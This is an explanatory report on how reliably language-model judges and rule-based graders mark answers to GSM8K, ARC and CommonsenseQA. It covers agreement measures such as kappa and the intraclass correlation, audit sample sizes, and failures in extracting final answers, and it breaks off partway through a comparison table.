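# Reliability of language models as graders of GSM8K, ARC and CommonsenseQA answers

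## The three benchmarks and the ways their answers are graded

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and researchers compare language models by the share of questions each model gets right. GSM8K (grade-school maths), ARC (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) are among the best known. Their makers supplied a correct answer to every question, called the reference answer, and the full set of reference answers is the answer key. The model under test (the candidate) writes free text, sometimes a page of it, so grading requires deciding whether that text gives the same answer as the key. Many research teams give this job to a second language model, the judge, which marks each answer correct or incorrect. The judge's mistakes can change the score just as the candidate's can, so the reliability of the score depends partly on how often the judge is right.

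### Where the questions came from

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K at OpenAI as a set of about 8,500 word problems, roughly 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and comes with a written solution that ends in a number. In one problem Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the candidate has to work out Jeff's share. The solution divides 100 by 5 to get Brad's 20 dollars, multiplies by 4 and ends at 80. (One model in the paper answered 400. A larger one correctly wrote down 5x = 100, took x to be 25 and answered 100.)

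Freelance contractors wrote the GSM8K problems and solutions, sometimes starting from seed questions generated by GPT-3. Other workers then solved every problem, and the team fixed or discarded any problem where their final answer differed from the original. In a second check of a smaller subset, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems, and Cobbe and colleagues estimate that this is the share of problems that are broken or ambiguous.

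ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from real school exams for pupils of about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) gathered the questions for *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018). About two thirds came from one anonymous content partner, and most of the rest from American state tests. The team split them into an Easy Set of 5,197 and a Challenge Set of 2,590. A question went into the Challenge Set if two simple programs both got it wrong. One program searched web text for a sentence that stated the answer, and the other chose the option whose words occur unusually often near the words of the question. Most questions have four labelled options. A typical Challenge question asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it, and offers luster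 (the answer), mass, weight and hardness. ARC is unrelated to ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has 12,247 questions with five options each. Crowd workers wrote the questions using ConceptNet, a database of links between everyday concepts. Each worker saw one concept, such as "river", and three others that ConceptNet relates to it in the same way, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker then wrote three questions, each answered by a different one of the three concepts and not by the other two, and added two more wrong options to each question. One question asks where on a river a person can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain, and waterfall is marked correct.

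Two other workers tried each CommonsenseQA question, and it stayed in the set if at least one of them picked the intended answer. This check is looser than GSM8K's, because a question could stay in even if one of the two workers picked a different answer. Talmor and colleagues also gave each of 100 questions to five new workers, and the majority vote matched the answer key 88.9% of the time.

### Three kinds of grader

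Two answers will show how the graders differ. The first is a correct response to the Jeff and Brad problem that Cobbe and colleagues print. The candidate lets x be Brad's share, writes x + 4x = 100, finds that x is 20 and ends with 80. In the second, which is invented, a candidate gets an open-answer version of the river question, without its five options, and writes "under the falls".

| Grader | What it sees | What it returns | The answer "80" | The answer "under the falls" |
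|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based grader | The response and the reference answer | Match or no match | Match | No match, because the word "waterfall" is missing |
| Answer matching | The question, the response and the reference answer | Correct or incorrect | Correct, if the judge reads 80 as the final answer | Correct, if the judge takes "falls" to mean "waterfall" |
| Judging without a reference | The question and the response | Correct or incorrect | Correct, if the judge's own working supports 80 | Correct, if the judge thinks the cup would fill there |

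A rule-based grader is an ordinary program that gives the same response the same mark every time and takes very little compute. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a typical one for GSM8K. It uses a text pattern to extract the last number in the response and marks the answer correct only if that number exactly equals the reference answer. For a multiple-choice question, the program can look for an option letter instead.

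In answer matching, a judge compares the candidate's answer with the reference answer. *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge on ARC, CommonsenseQA and seven other question sets. The prompt contains the question, the candidate's answer and the reference answer. It tells GPT-4 to accept a response that says more than the reference answer, as long as the two don't conflict, and to ignore differences in punctuation and phrasing. GPT-4 returns only the word "Correct" or "Incorrect". This task requires recognising when two pieces of text give the same answer, but no knowledge of science or arithmetic.

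Without a reference answer, the judge has to decide for itself whether an answer is correct. When Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K, they trained a model called a verifier to read a problem and a proposed solution and estimate the probability that the solution was right. They then had a candidate write 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier rated highest. More recent work mostly uses general-purpose models with no special training. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) gave each judge the problem and the candidate's answer, let it reason in writing, and took its final "correct" or "incorrect" as the mark. They tested this on nine sets of problems, including GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

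The two kinds of judge would apply different tests to an answer like "below a weir". A judge given the reference answer has to decide whether a weir is a kind of waterfall. A judge given only the question has to decide whether a person could fill a cup there, and nothing in its input shows that the question's author was thinking of waterfalls.

### Why use a judge when there is a key

Part of the reason is the text around the answer. If the candidate had added that this leaves 20 dollars for Brad, a program that takes the last number would have marked a right answer wrong. Such errors can be common. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the original marking protocol had labelled 747 of 2,400 answers to GSM8K problems (31%) wrong although they were right. Requiring a fixed closing line helps only when candidates comply, and *The Importance of Being Statistically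 Earnest* (2026) documents models that leave it out. Long reasoning makes the answer harder to extract, because a response may mention many numbers or several options before the final one. For that reason, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used both a strict and a flexible extraction rule on ARC.

Myrzakhan and colleagues argue that multiple-choice scores reflect letter preferences and guessing as well as knowledge. Models tend to favour certain option letters whatever the options contain, and a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing (a fifth with five options). Removing the options eliminates both effects, but it also means a program can no longer grade an answer by checking its letter. Some questions make no sense without their options, and the rest can be answered in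 any wording. Removing the options is a practice that predates today's language-model judges. *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* (2021) presented a direct-answer version of ARC with 1,397 test questions.

Lu and colleagues hide the reference answer from the judge because they are interested in the situation outside a benchmark, where a model meets new problems and no answer key exists. A benchmark is a convenient place to test the judge because the researchers have the key and can check its grades.

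### What counts as ground truth

Studies of judges usually report how often the judge agrees with "ground truth". This can mean the answer key, the judgment of a person who compares the answer with the key, or the judgment of a person who solves the question, and agreement with each supports a different claim.

Lu and colleagues extract the candidate's final answer and count it as correct only if it exactly matches the answer key. This method can grade thousands of answers for very little money, and it supports the claim that a judge agrees with the benchmark's makers about final answers. It does not check the reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

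The program that compares responses with the answer key can also make errors, which then become part of the labels used as ground truth. A judge scored against the original labels in *Operational Proto-Introspection* would have lost marks for accepting any of those 747 correct answers. Some studies leave out responses their rules cannot handle. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which compares parsed numbers on GSM8K, excluded 1,682 of 63,876 records from its two maths sets because the response broke off, the generation failed or the reference answer could not be parsed. Its results therefore cover only the answers its rules could label.

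A person who compares a candidate's answer with the reference answer is doing the same task as an answer-matching judge, so agreement between them shows that the judge matches answers as a person would. It doesn't reveal errors in the reference answers, because both treat those as correct. Myrzakhan and colleagues checked 100 randomly drawn GPT-4 marks in this way and found an error rate below 5%. They did the checking themselves, and the sample is small enough that four errors would be compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 10%. CommonsenseQA makes up only 3% of their question collection, so a random draw of 100 would contain about three of its questions. The check is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4 could match short answers in general, but almost no evidence of how well it did so on CommonsenseQA.

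Showing that the judge is right where the answer key is wrong, or that it can tell good reasoning from bad, requires a person to work through the question. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) uses human labels of this kind, which mark the first wrong step in a solution or record that there is none. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 97.1% of GSM8K solutions without an error but found the first wrong step in only 4.8% of those with one, a gap that comparing final answers would not have shown.

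But this standard is expensive, and people make mistakes too. The majority vote of five workers differs from the CommonsenseQA key on about one question in nine, and we can't tell from that figure alone whether the workers or the key were wrong. A study that relies on human solvers needs several of them and a way to resolve their disagreements.

### How much room is left

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated that, if the trend held, a model fine-tuned on GSM8K would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, some 57,000 times as many as the largest model they used. GPT-4 has since reached 92%, according to HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. *What Is GSM8K?*, a glossary entry by the evaluation vendor Future AGI, says every leading model was above 98% by May 2026. It lists no scores to support the figure, but the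 figure is plausible. Scores that high would leave almost nothing to measure. If 1.7% of the problems are broken, they could account for nearly all the errors of a model at 98%. Two models at 98.0% and 98.5% differ by five problems in a thousand, while the same estimate implies that 17 in a thousand are broken.

This is usually called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are close to the highest anyone has observed. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, and in 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old.

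ARC and CommonsenseQA both date from 2018, so that base rate applies to them, but it can't replace actual scores. Recent scores for the leading models are hard to find because developers tend to drop old benchmarks from their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes this for two other ageing tests, MMLU and MATH-500, and adds that a missing score does not prove saturation, since a developer may have other reasons to leave it out. The ceiling on CommonsenseQA is also unclear. A model that scored well above 89% would agree with the key more often than the majority vote of five people did, which might reflect better common sense or a better understanding of how the question writers thought.

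Researchers still use all three sets, mostly for purposes other than ranking the leading models. The EngGPT2 comparison uses ARC and GSM8K to compare smaller open models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has judges compare pairs of correct solutions to easy questions, then uses the results to predict how well the models will do on hard ones. ARC's Challenge Set is one of its sources. Studies of grading need wrong answers, which weaker models still provide. Across the six test conditions in *Auditing the Judge*, drawn from GSM8K and a harder set called MATH, between 6.1% and 49.4% of answers were wrong. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K and CommonsenseQA to test whether models of 7 and 8 billion parameters can learn to give low confidence to answers that are likely to be wrong. They also checked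 whether their results depended on the choice of judge.

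## Measuring agreement between a judge and human graders

Researchers test a judge by having it mark answers that people have already marked, then comparing the two sets of marks. There are several ways to measure agreement, and the same judge can look excellent on one measure and poor on another. In an invented example, people mark 1,000 answers from a strong candidate and find 950 correct and 50 wrong. The judge accepts 940 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones.

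| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mark it correct | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| People mark it wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's and the human's marks match, here (940 + 20) / 1,000, or 96%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct, here 30 / 50, or 60%. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it marks incorrect, here 10 / 950, or about 1%. So this judge marks most of the wrong answers correct despite 96% agreement. Even a judge that accepted every answer would reach 95% agreement, because 95% of the answers are right.

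### Correcting for chance

Two graders can agree often without looking at the answers. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the arithmetic for a label that applies to 95% of items. If two graders each assign the label at random 95% of the time, they will both assign it to 90.25% of items (0.95 × 0.95) and both withhold it from another 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5% of items.

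Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that a grader could have gained over chance:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. In the example, people accept 95% of answers and the judge accepts 97%, so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.923. Kappa is then 0.037 / 0.077, or about 0.48, which means the observed agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

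Scott's pi uses the same formula but assumes that both graders accept at the same underlying rate, which it takes to be the average of the two. Here that is 96%, P<sub>e</sub> is 0.96² + 0.04², or 0.9232, and pi is also about 0.48. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, started out with kappa and switched to pi. Their reason was that kappa works out chance from each grader's own habits, so a judge's excess leniency becomes part of the baseline, although leniency is one of the things a study of judges is trying to measure. (One formula in their appendix, under the name of Scott's pi, contains kappa's chance term. Anyone recomputing their figures should use the definition they give earlier.)

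The two measures diverge when the judge is much more lenient than human graders. Suppose the same judge, still making each kind of error at the same rate, grades a weaker candidate that gets half its answers wrong.

| | 5% of answers wrong | 50% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96% | 69% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Scott's pi | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| False acceptance rate | 60% | 60% |
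| False rejection rate | 1% | 1% |

Agreement drops by 27 points between the columns, although the judge is the same. Kappa changes less in this case, but it can change a great deal. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes as fit for breeding or not and agreed on 53 of them (88%). They agreed on "yes" for 52 eyes and on "no" for only one, and kappa was 0.18. If the same 53 agreements were split 27 to 26, kappa would be 0.77. In *CheckerBench* (2026), an example from code analysis, Claude Opus 5 as judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92.7% of 600 judgments. The two labels were fairly evenly balanced, and kappa was 0.85, far higher than in the 1,000-answer example even though agreement was lower.

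Some statisticians regard this sensitivity as a defect of kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that it becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60% of cases, and shows that an alternative, Gwet's AC1, stays close to the raw agreement. That stability is not much help for grading benchmark answers, because AC1 is 0.96 in the 1,000-answer example even though the judge misses 60% of the wrong answers.

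In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that chance correction suits two graders of equal standing and is irrelevant where one set of marks is known to be right. If a study needs a single number, they recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It is 69% in both columns above. They also show that the choice of measure can decide which judge a team picks. In a set of 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a rule, one judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the rest, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scores higher on plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

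Balanced accuracy does not show whether a judge is lenient or harsh, because both kinds of judge can have the same average. Reports should therefore give both error rates, the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of correct answers rejected. Like balanced accuracy, these rates apply to another candidate model only if its wrong answers are about as easy to spot, and a strong model's mistakes may well be harder to catch than a weak model's.

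### Why GSM8K makes agreement look high

When a candidate gets nearly every question on a benchmark right, the judge has hardly any wrong answers to catch. *Auditing the Judge* tested conditions in which between 6.1% and 49.4% of answers were wrong. The judge from the example would agree with people on about 95% of answers at the low end of that range and 70% at the high end. If a candidate gets 98% of GSM8K right, a judge that accepts every answer would reach 98% agreement, so a high figure on GSM8K partly reflects the candidate's accuracy.

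Many of the remaining wrong answers may come from flawed questions, which later counts found to be more common than the 1.7% that Cobbe and colleagues estimated. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 random problems from the GSM8K test set and looked at those where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the answer key. The key was wrong for 11 problems and another 9 were ambiguous, 2% in total. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) were stricter in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* From a sample of 300 problems, they inspected each one that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They removed 26 as badly written and corrected the key for one more, about 9% of the sample, although their introduction gives 5% for GSM8K. Both counts are minimums, since neither method finds flawed problems on which the models agree with the key.

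Errors in the answer key can inflate a judge's measured false acceptance rate. A candidate that scores 98% against the key is marked wrong on 20 of 1,000 problems. If it gave the true answer to all 11 wrongly keyed problems, more than half of those 20 answers are right. A judge that accepts those 11 without seeing a reference answer is correct, but a study that treats the key as ground truth will count them as false acceptances. Vendrow and colleagues also found genuine model errors among the flawed questions, so someone has to read the answers rather than dismiss all the remaining disagreements with the key as noise.

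Human graders aren't perfectly consistent, but they come close on short factual answers. When Thakur and colleagues studied trivia answers, individual graders matched the majority vote 98.5% of the time.

### Grades on a numerical scale

Some studies ask the judge for a number, say from 0 to 10, and for those the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It rests on an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in the grades into a part due to the items (some deserve higher grades), a part due to the graders (some grade higher across the board) and a remainder. For n items and k graders, the version for a single grader is:

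ICC = (MS<sub>items</sub> − MS<sub>error</sub>) / (MS<sub>items</sub> + (k − 1) MS<sub>error</sub> + (k/n)(MS<sub>graders</sub> − MS<sub>error</sub>))

Each MS is a mean square, which measures how much variation comes from one source. The ICC approaches 1 when nearly all the variation comes from real differences between items. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls if the judge's grades are consistently two points too high.

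Like kappa, the ICC can be low even when disagreements are small, if the items all deserve similar grades. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that human and model grades differed by an average of about 10% of the scale on each of two tasks, but the ICC was 0.91 for rating how similar two sentences are and 0.58 for rating summaries.

Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of scale affects agreement. Twelve graduate students and six language models graded the same 150 items, 25 from each of six question sets, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The team compared the students' average grade for each item with the models' average. Over all six sets, the 0–5 scale gave the best agreement and 0–10 the worst. Li and colleagues call two of the sets objective-like, STS-B (sentence similarity) and ToxiGen (whether a statement is toxic).

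| ICC between the human and model averages | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six sets | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |

The scale that did best overall did not do best on one of the two objective tasks. With 25 items per task, gaps of a few hundredths could easily be noise. ICC values for the averaged scores of six models also overstate how well any single model agrees with human graders. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o reached 0.82 over all the sets and Mistral 7B only 0.60. Neither objective task resembles marking a sum or a science answer. The closest of the six tasks is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The judges saw no reference answers for it, and the best ICC was 0.57. Answers to GSM8K, ARC and CommonsenseQA are either right or wrong, so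 a judge that gives only those two marks does not need a choice of scale.

### Comparing judges with one another

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of judges, with about 541,000 judgments collected from 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. The study used MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, not GSM8K, ARC or CommonsenseQA. In all three benchmarks, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. MT-Bench labels record which response human experts preferred. JudgeBench labels depend on objective correctness, in mathematics and coding among other subjects, so it is the closest of the three to marking benchmark answers.

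Raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was between 79% and 85% and kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51, with gaps of 34 to 41 percentage points. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement explains only part of the 34 to 41 point gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. MT-Bench has three labels (one response is better, the other is better, or they tie). If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the best judge's 0.51. Most of the difference probably comes from ties, because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and their kappa appears to include them. Balanced labels also lower chance agreement, rather than raising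 it as they write. On RewardBench, the reported kappa is close to what chance agreement would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time, which implies a kappa of 0.89 if the two labels are equally common, and the reported value is 0.88. The warning against raw percentages still holds.

The judges' ranking also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the full list of ranks shows 15.) Ranks in the middle of the MT-Bench table mean little, because a kappa of 0.465 puts a judge fifth and 0.441 puts it twelfth. On JudgeBench the same judges range from 0.27 to 0.88, so Llama's low rank there reflects a real weakness. Similarly, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench 83% of the time but picked the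 objectively correct response on JudgeBench only 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. How well a judge predicts which chatbot reply people like is therefore a poor basis for choosing one for GSM8K. The study switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even, and some might do much better on the mathematical items with reasoning on.

### When a judge disagrees with itself

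A judge can also give the same answer different marks on different runs. Reliability in the narrow sense is whether a grader repeats its marks, and validity is whether the marks measure what they should. Studies of repeat runs often use Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can compare more than two sets of marks. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

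Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with identical prompts. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article, a two-way decision much like marking an answer correct or incorrect. Alpha between the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. All three were less consistent when choosing between chatbot conversations, where even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

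Norman and colleagues found their judges far steadier, with an average alpha of 0.94 on MT-Bench, but they used other models and set the temperature (which controls the randomness in word choice) to zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier advise against removing the randomness because doing so lowered balanced accuracy in their tests, but the drop was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the usual variation between runs. Taking the majority of three runs helped more, adding 1.2 to 2.5 points. They did not test objective tasks such as marking arithmetic, so their alphas may be a poor guide to reliability on GSM8K.

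High repeatability is weak evidence of good judgment. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, with an alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but also the strongest position bias. Each pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would favour each position half the time, but Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, swapping the order changed its verdict in 37% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash combined high repeatability with a milder version of the same bias. Position bias can't occur when a judge marks one answer at a time, but other constant faults can. For example, a judge that accepts every answer would have perfect repeatability. Repeat runs are still worth doing because they need no human marks and reveal when a judge is too erratic to be valid.

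### What an audit of 100 answers can establish

Many studies check their judge by having a person re-mark a random sample of about 100 answers, as Myrzakhan and colleagues did. When overall agreement is high, a sample of that size estimates it to within about six percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out a very poor judge.

A random sample of 100 answers from the example is far too small to estimate the false acceptance rate. It will contain about five wrong answers on average, and one sample in eight or nine will contain two or fewer. If the judge accepts three of five wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for its false acceptance rate runs from 15% to 95%. Even if it rejects all five, the true rate could still be as high as 52%.

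The number of wrong answers in the audit determines how precisely it can measure the judge's error rate on them. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives a margin of about ten percentage points either way for a rate measured on 100 cases, which is the margin for rates near one half. To get 100 wrong answers from a candidate that is right 95% of the time, people would have to mark about 2,000 answers drawn at random. On GSM8K, a program can reduce this work by picking out the answers whose final number differs from the key, and people can then check 100 of those. This doesn't work for an open-answer version of ARC or CommonsenseQA, because an answer worded differently from the key may still be right.

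An audit can also be used to correct the judge's marks, which is more useful than only validating the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores too often show differences that don't exist. For numerical scores, the risk was greatest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. Some risk also remained for binary marks validated by kappa. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the judge marks every answer, people mark a random sample, and the average difference between their marks on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall score.

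In the 1,000-answer example, the judge's score of 97% is two points too high, and a large enough audit would correct it to 95%. With an audit of 100 answers, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 3.9 points, compared with about 4.3 points if the 100 human marks were used alone. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using in this way if the squared correlation between its marks and the human marks is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation for the judge with 96% agreement is 0.25.

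Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human marks. Even that minimum is low for a benchmark where nearly all answers are correct, since almost half of all random samples of 15 from the example would contain no wrong answer. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that there is little guidance on how many human marks a study needs, and calculates sample sizes from the statistical power the researchers want. Kim's design also assigns human graders more of the kinds of answers for which the judge's marks predict human marks poorly.

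## Finding the final answer in a response

A grader that compares a response with the reference answer has to do three things. It has to locate the candidate's final answer in the text, normalise it (put it into a standard form) and check whether it equals the reference answer. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the whole procedure as

E(q, r, a<sub>ref</sub>) = ψ(ε(q, r), a<sub>ref</sub>)

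where q is the question, r the response and a<sub>ref</sub> the reference answer. The function ε takes everything in the response that could be an answer and selects the one that fits the question best. The function ψ normalises that answer and returns 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

A rule-based grader runs these three steps separately, so a person can check which number it extracted. A judge usually does all three at once and returns only its mark, which makes its mistakes harder to trace.

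### Where each step can fail

In an invented GSM8K-style problem, a ribbon is made of four 25-centimetre pieces, and the candidate has to find its length in centimetres. The reference answer is 100. All three responses below give the right length, but a program that compares the last number in each with the reference answer rejects them.

| End of the response | Number extracted | Step that fails |
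|---|---|---|
| "So 90. Wait, 4 × 25 is 100, so my first answer was wrong, not 90." | 90 | Locating the final answer |
| "The 4 pieces make one hundred centimetres." | 4 | Normalising (the words have to become digits) |
| "The ribbon is 1 metre long." | 1 | Comparing (the units differ) |

Better rules can fix the second and third cases. A program can turn number words into digits, strip commas and currency signs, and convert metres to centimetres. A revised answer is harder to handle, because the last number in a response may not be the candidate's final answer, and a program would have to understand the sentence to tell whether it is. Chen and colleagues' human annotators counted the later answer when a candidate replaced its first one after a calculation, and marked a response incorrect if it contained no final answer. They also rejected responses unrelated to the question that happened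 to contain the right answer, which a last-number rule would accept.

On ARC, the usual problem is extracting the option letter. In the mineral question quoted earlier, the right answer is luster, option A. A candidate that writes "Luster, because the others need a test" has answered correctly, but a program that looks for an option letter finds none and marks the answer wrong. A looser pattern that accepts any standalone capital letter from A to D can mark wrong answers correct. It would match the first word of "A person can see how hard a mineral is" and accept that answer as option A.

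The letter and the text can also contradict each other, as in "(B) luster" when the correct answer is "(A) luster". Two research teams chose different rules for this case. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to go by the text, which makes "(B) luster" correct. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, told theirs to record "no valid answer", which makes it wrong. Two careful people can therefore give the same ARC answer different marks, and a judge can agree with either of them only by accident unless its prompt states which rule to use. Chen and colleagues left their rule out of the prompt they gave their judges. Under that prompt, a response is correct if it clearly indicates either the right letter or the right text, so "(A) mass" could pass although it fails under the annotators' rule.

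### Text patterns against a small trained model

In May 2024, Yu and colleagues measured how often the usual text patterns correctly identify the final answer in a response. They took the patterns from LM Eval Harness, OpenCompass and UltraEval, three evaluation frameworks (software that runs a model through many benchmarks and marks its answers). A typical pattern finds a phrase like "The answer is" and takes whatever follows. The team compared the patterns with xFinder, a set of small models they trained on 26,900 examples to read a question and a response and return the final answer, or "no valid answer" if there is none. The smallest of these models has half a billion parameters.

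The test used 4,961 responses from ten models, and two people labelled the final answer in each. ARC supplied 65% of the questions answered with a letter and 89% of those answered with the text of an option. All of the maths questions came from GSM8K.

| Share of final answers extracted correctly | Option letters (mostly ARC) | Option text (mostly ARC) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEval | 60.6% | not supported | 47.7% |
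| OpenCompass | 81.0% | not supported | 74.8% |
| LM Eval Harness | 85.0% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| xFinder, smallest model | 97.4% | 96.8% | 92.8% |

So even the better patterns missed about a quarter of the final answers on GSM8K. xFinder had an advantage in this test because its training examples came from the same ten models and mostly the same question sets. But its accuracy fell only slightly on eleven new sets, including CommonsenseQA. On these sets, the smallest xFinder model extracted 93.4% of answers correctly, compared with 67.8% for LM Eval Harness and, among answers in formats it supports, 74.4% for OpenCompass. GPT-4, prompted to do the same extraction without special training, got 69.6% right.

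Many extraction errors don't change the mark. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the key is C and the candidate writes that (A) is not the answer and that the correct one is (D). OpenCompass extracted A instead of D, but since both are wrong, it still gave the right mark. Because of such cases, OpenCompass gave the right mark on 88.7% of responses in the new sets, although it extracted the right answer from only 74.4%.

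Extraction errors lower the scores of accurate candidates most, because an error nearly always loses the candidate a point when its answer was right and almost never when it was wrong. A candidate that gets 98% of GSM8K right will lose a point for nearly every answer the program misses, while one that gets 10% right will hardly be affected. The candidates in the xFinder tests were small and often wrong, so the errors in their marks understate how much the same patterns would lower the score of a strong candidate that wrote in the same style.

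The team also scored ten candidates with each set of patterns, using the same responses each time. Some results for lettered and numerical questions are below.

| Candidate and benchmark | LM Eval Harness | OpenCompass | UltraEval | xFinder (0.5 / 8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.3% | 77.0% | 2.2% | 80.2% / 80.3% |
| InternLM2 7B, GSM8K | 50.8% | 49.5% | 5.1% | 58.6% / 63.1% |
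| Llama 3 8B, ARC Challenge | 77.9% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 78.0% / 78.0% |
| Gemma 7B, ARC Challenge | 35.1% | 50.8% | 45.9% | 70.8% / 71.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B, CommonsenseQA | 74.8% | 83.4% | 60.2% | 83.4% / 83.6% |

Llama 3 8B scores the same on ARC with all the extraction patterns tested, but better patterns raise Gemma 7B's score by as much as 36 points. This is because the two models phrase their answers differently. Comparing them with LM Eval Harness's patterns would show a gap of 43 points, when the real gap is about 7.

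The 2.2% for Llama 3 8B looks implausibly low, but UltraEval might have produced a normal score with its own prompts. Yu and colleagues copied only the extraction patterns and used their own prompts throughout, whereas a framework's own prompts may ask for the format its patterns expect. xFinder's results also need caution, because in the InternLM2 row two versions trained on the same examples differ by 4.5 points on the same responses.

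### General judges and trained verifiers

By 2025 candidates were writing much longer responses. Chen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on xFinder, built a larger test for such responses. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 candidates on 24 benchmarks and drew two test collections from them. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, and then people labelled every response in both collections. The team also trained verifiers, called xVerify, which read the question, the whole response and the reference answer and return "correct" or "incorrect". Most labels in the verifiers' training data came from GPT-4o alone.

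The table gives the share of responses in the main test on which each grader's mark matched the label.

| Grader | Kind | Multiple choice | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Eval Harness | Rules | 68.2% | 28.3% |
| OpenCompass | Rules | 72.5% | 84.7% |
| Math-Verify | Rules for mathematical expressions | 53.8% | 86.7% |
| JudgeLM 33B | Judge trained to score responses | 43.2% | 46.0% |
| CompassJudger 32B | Judge trained for general evaluation | 95.4% | 84.3% |
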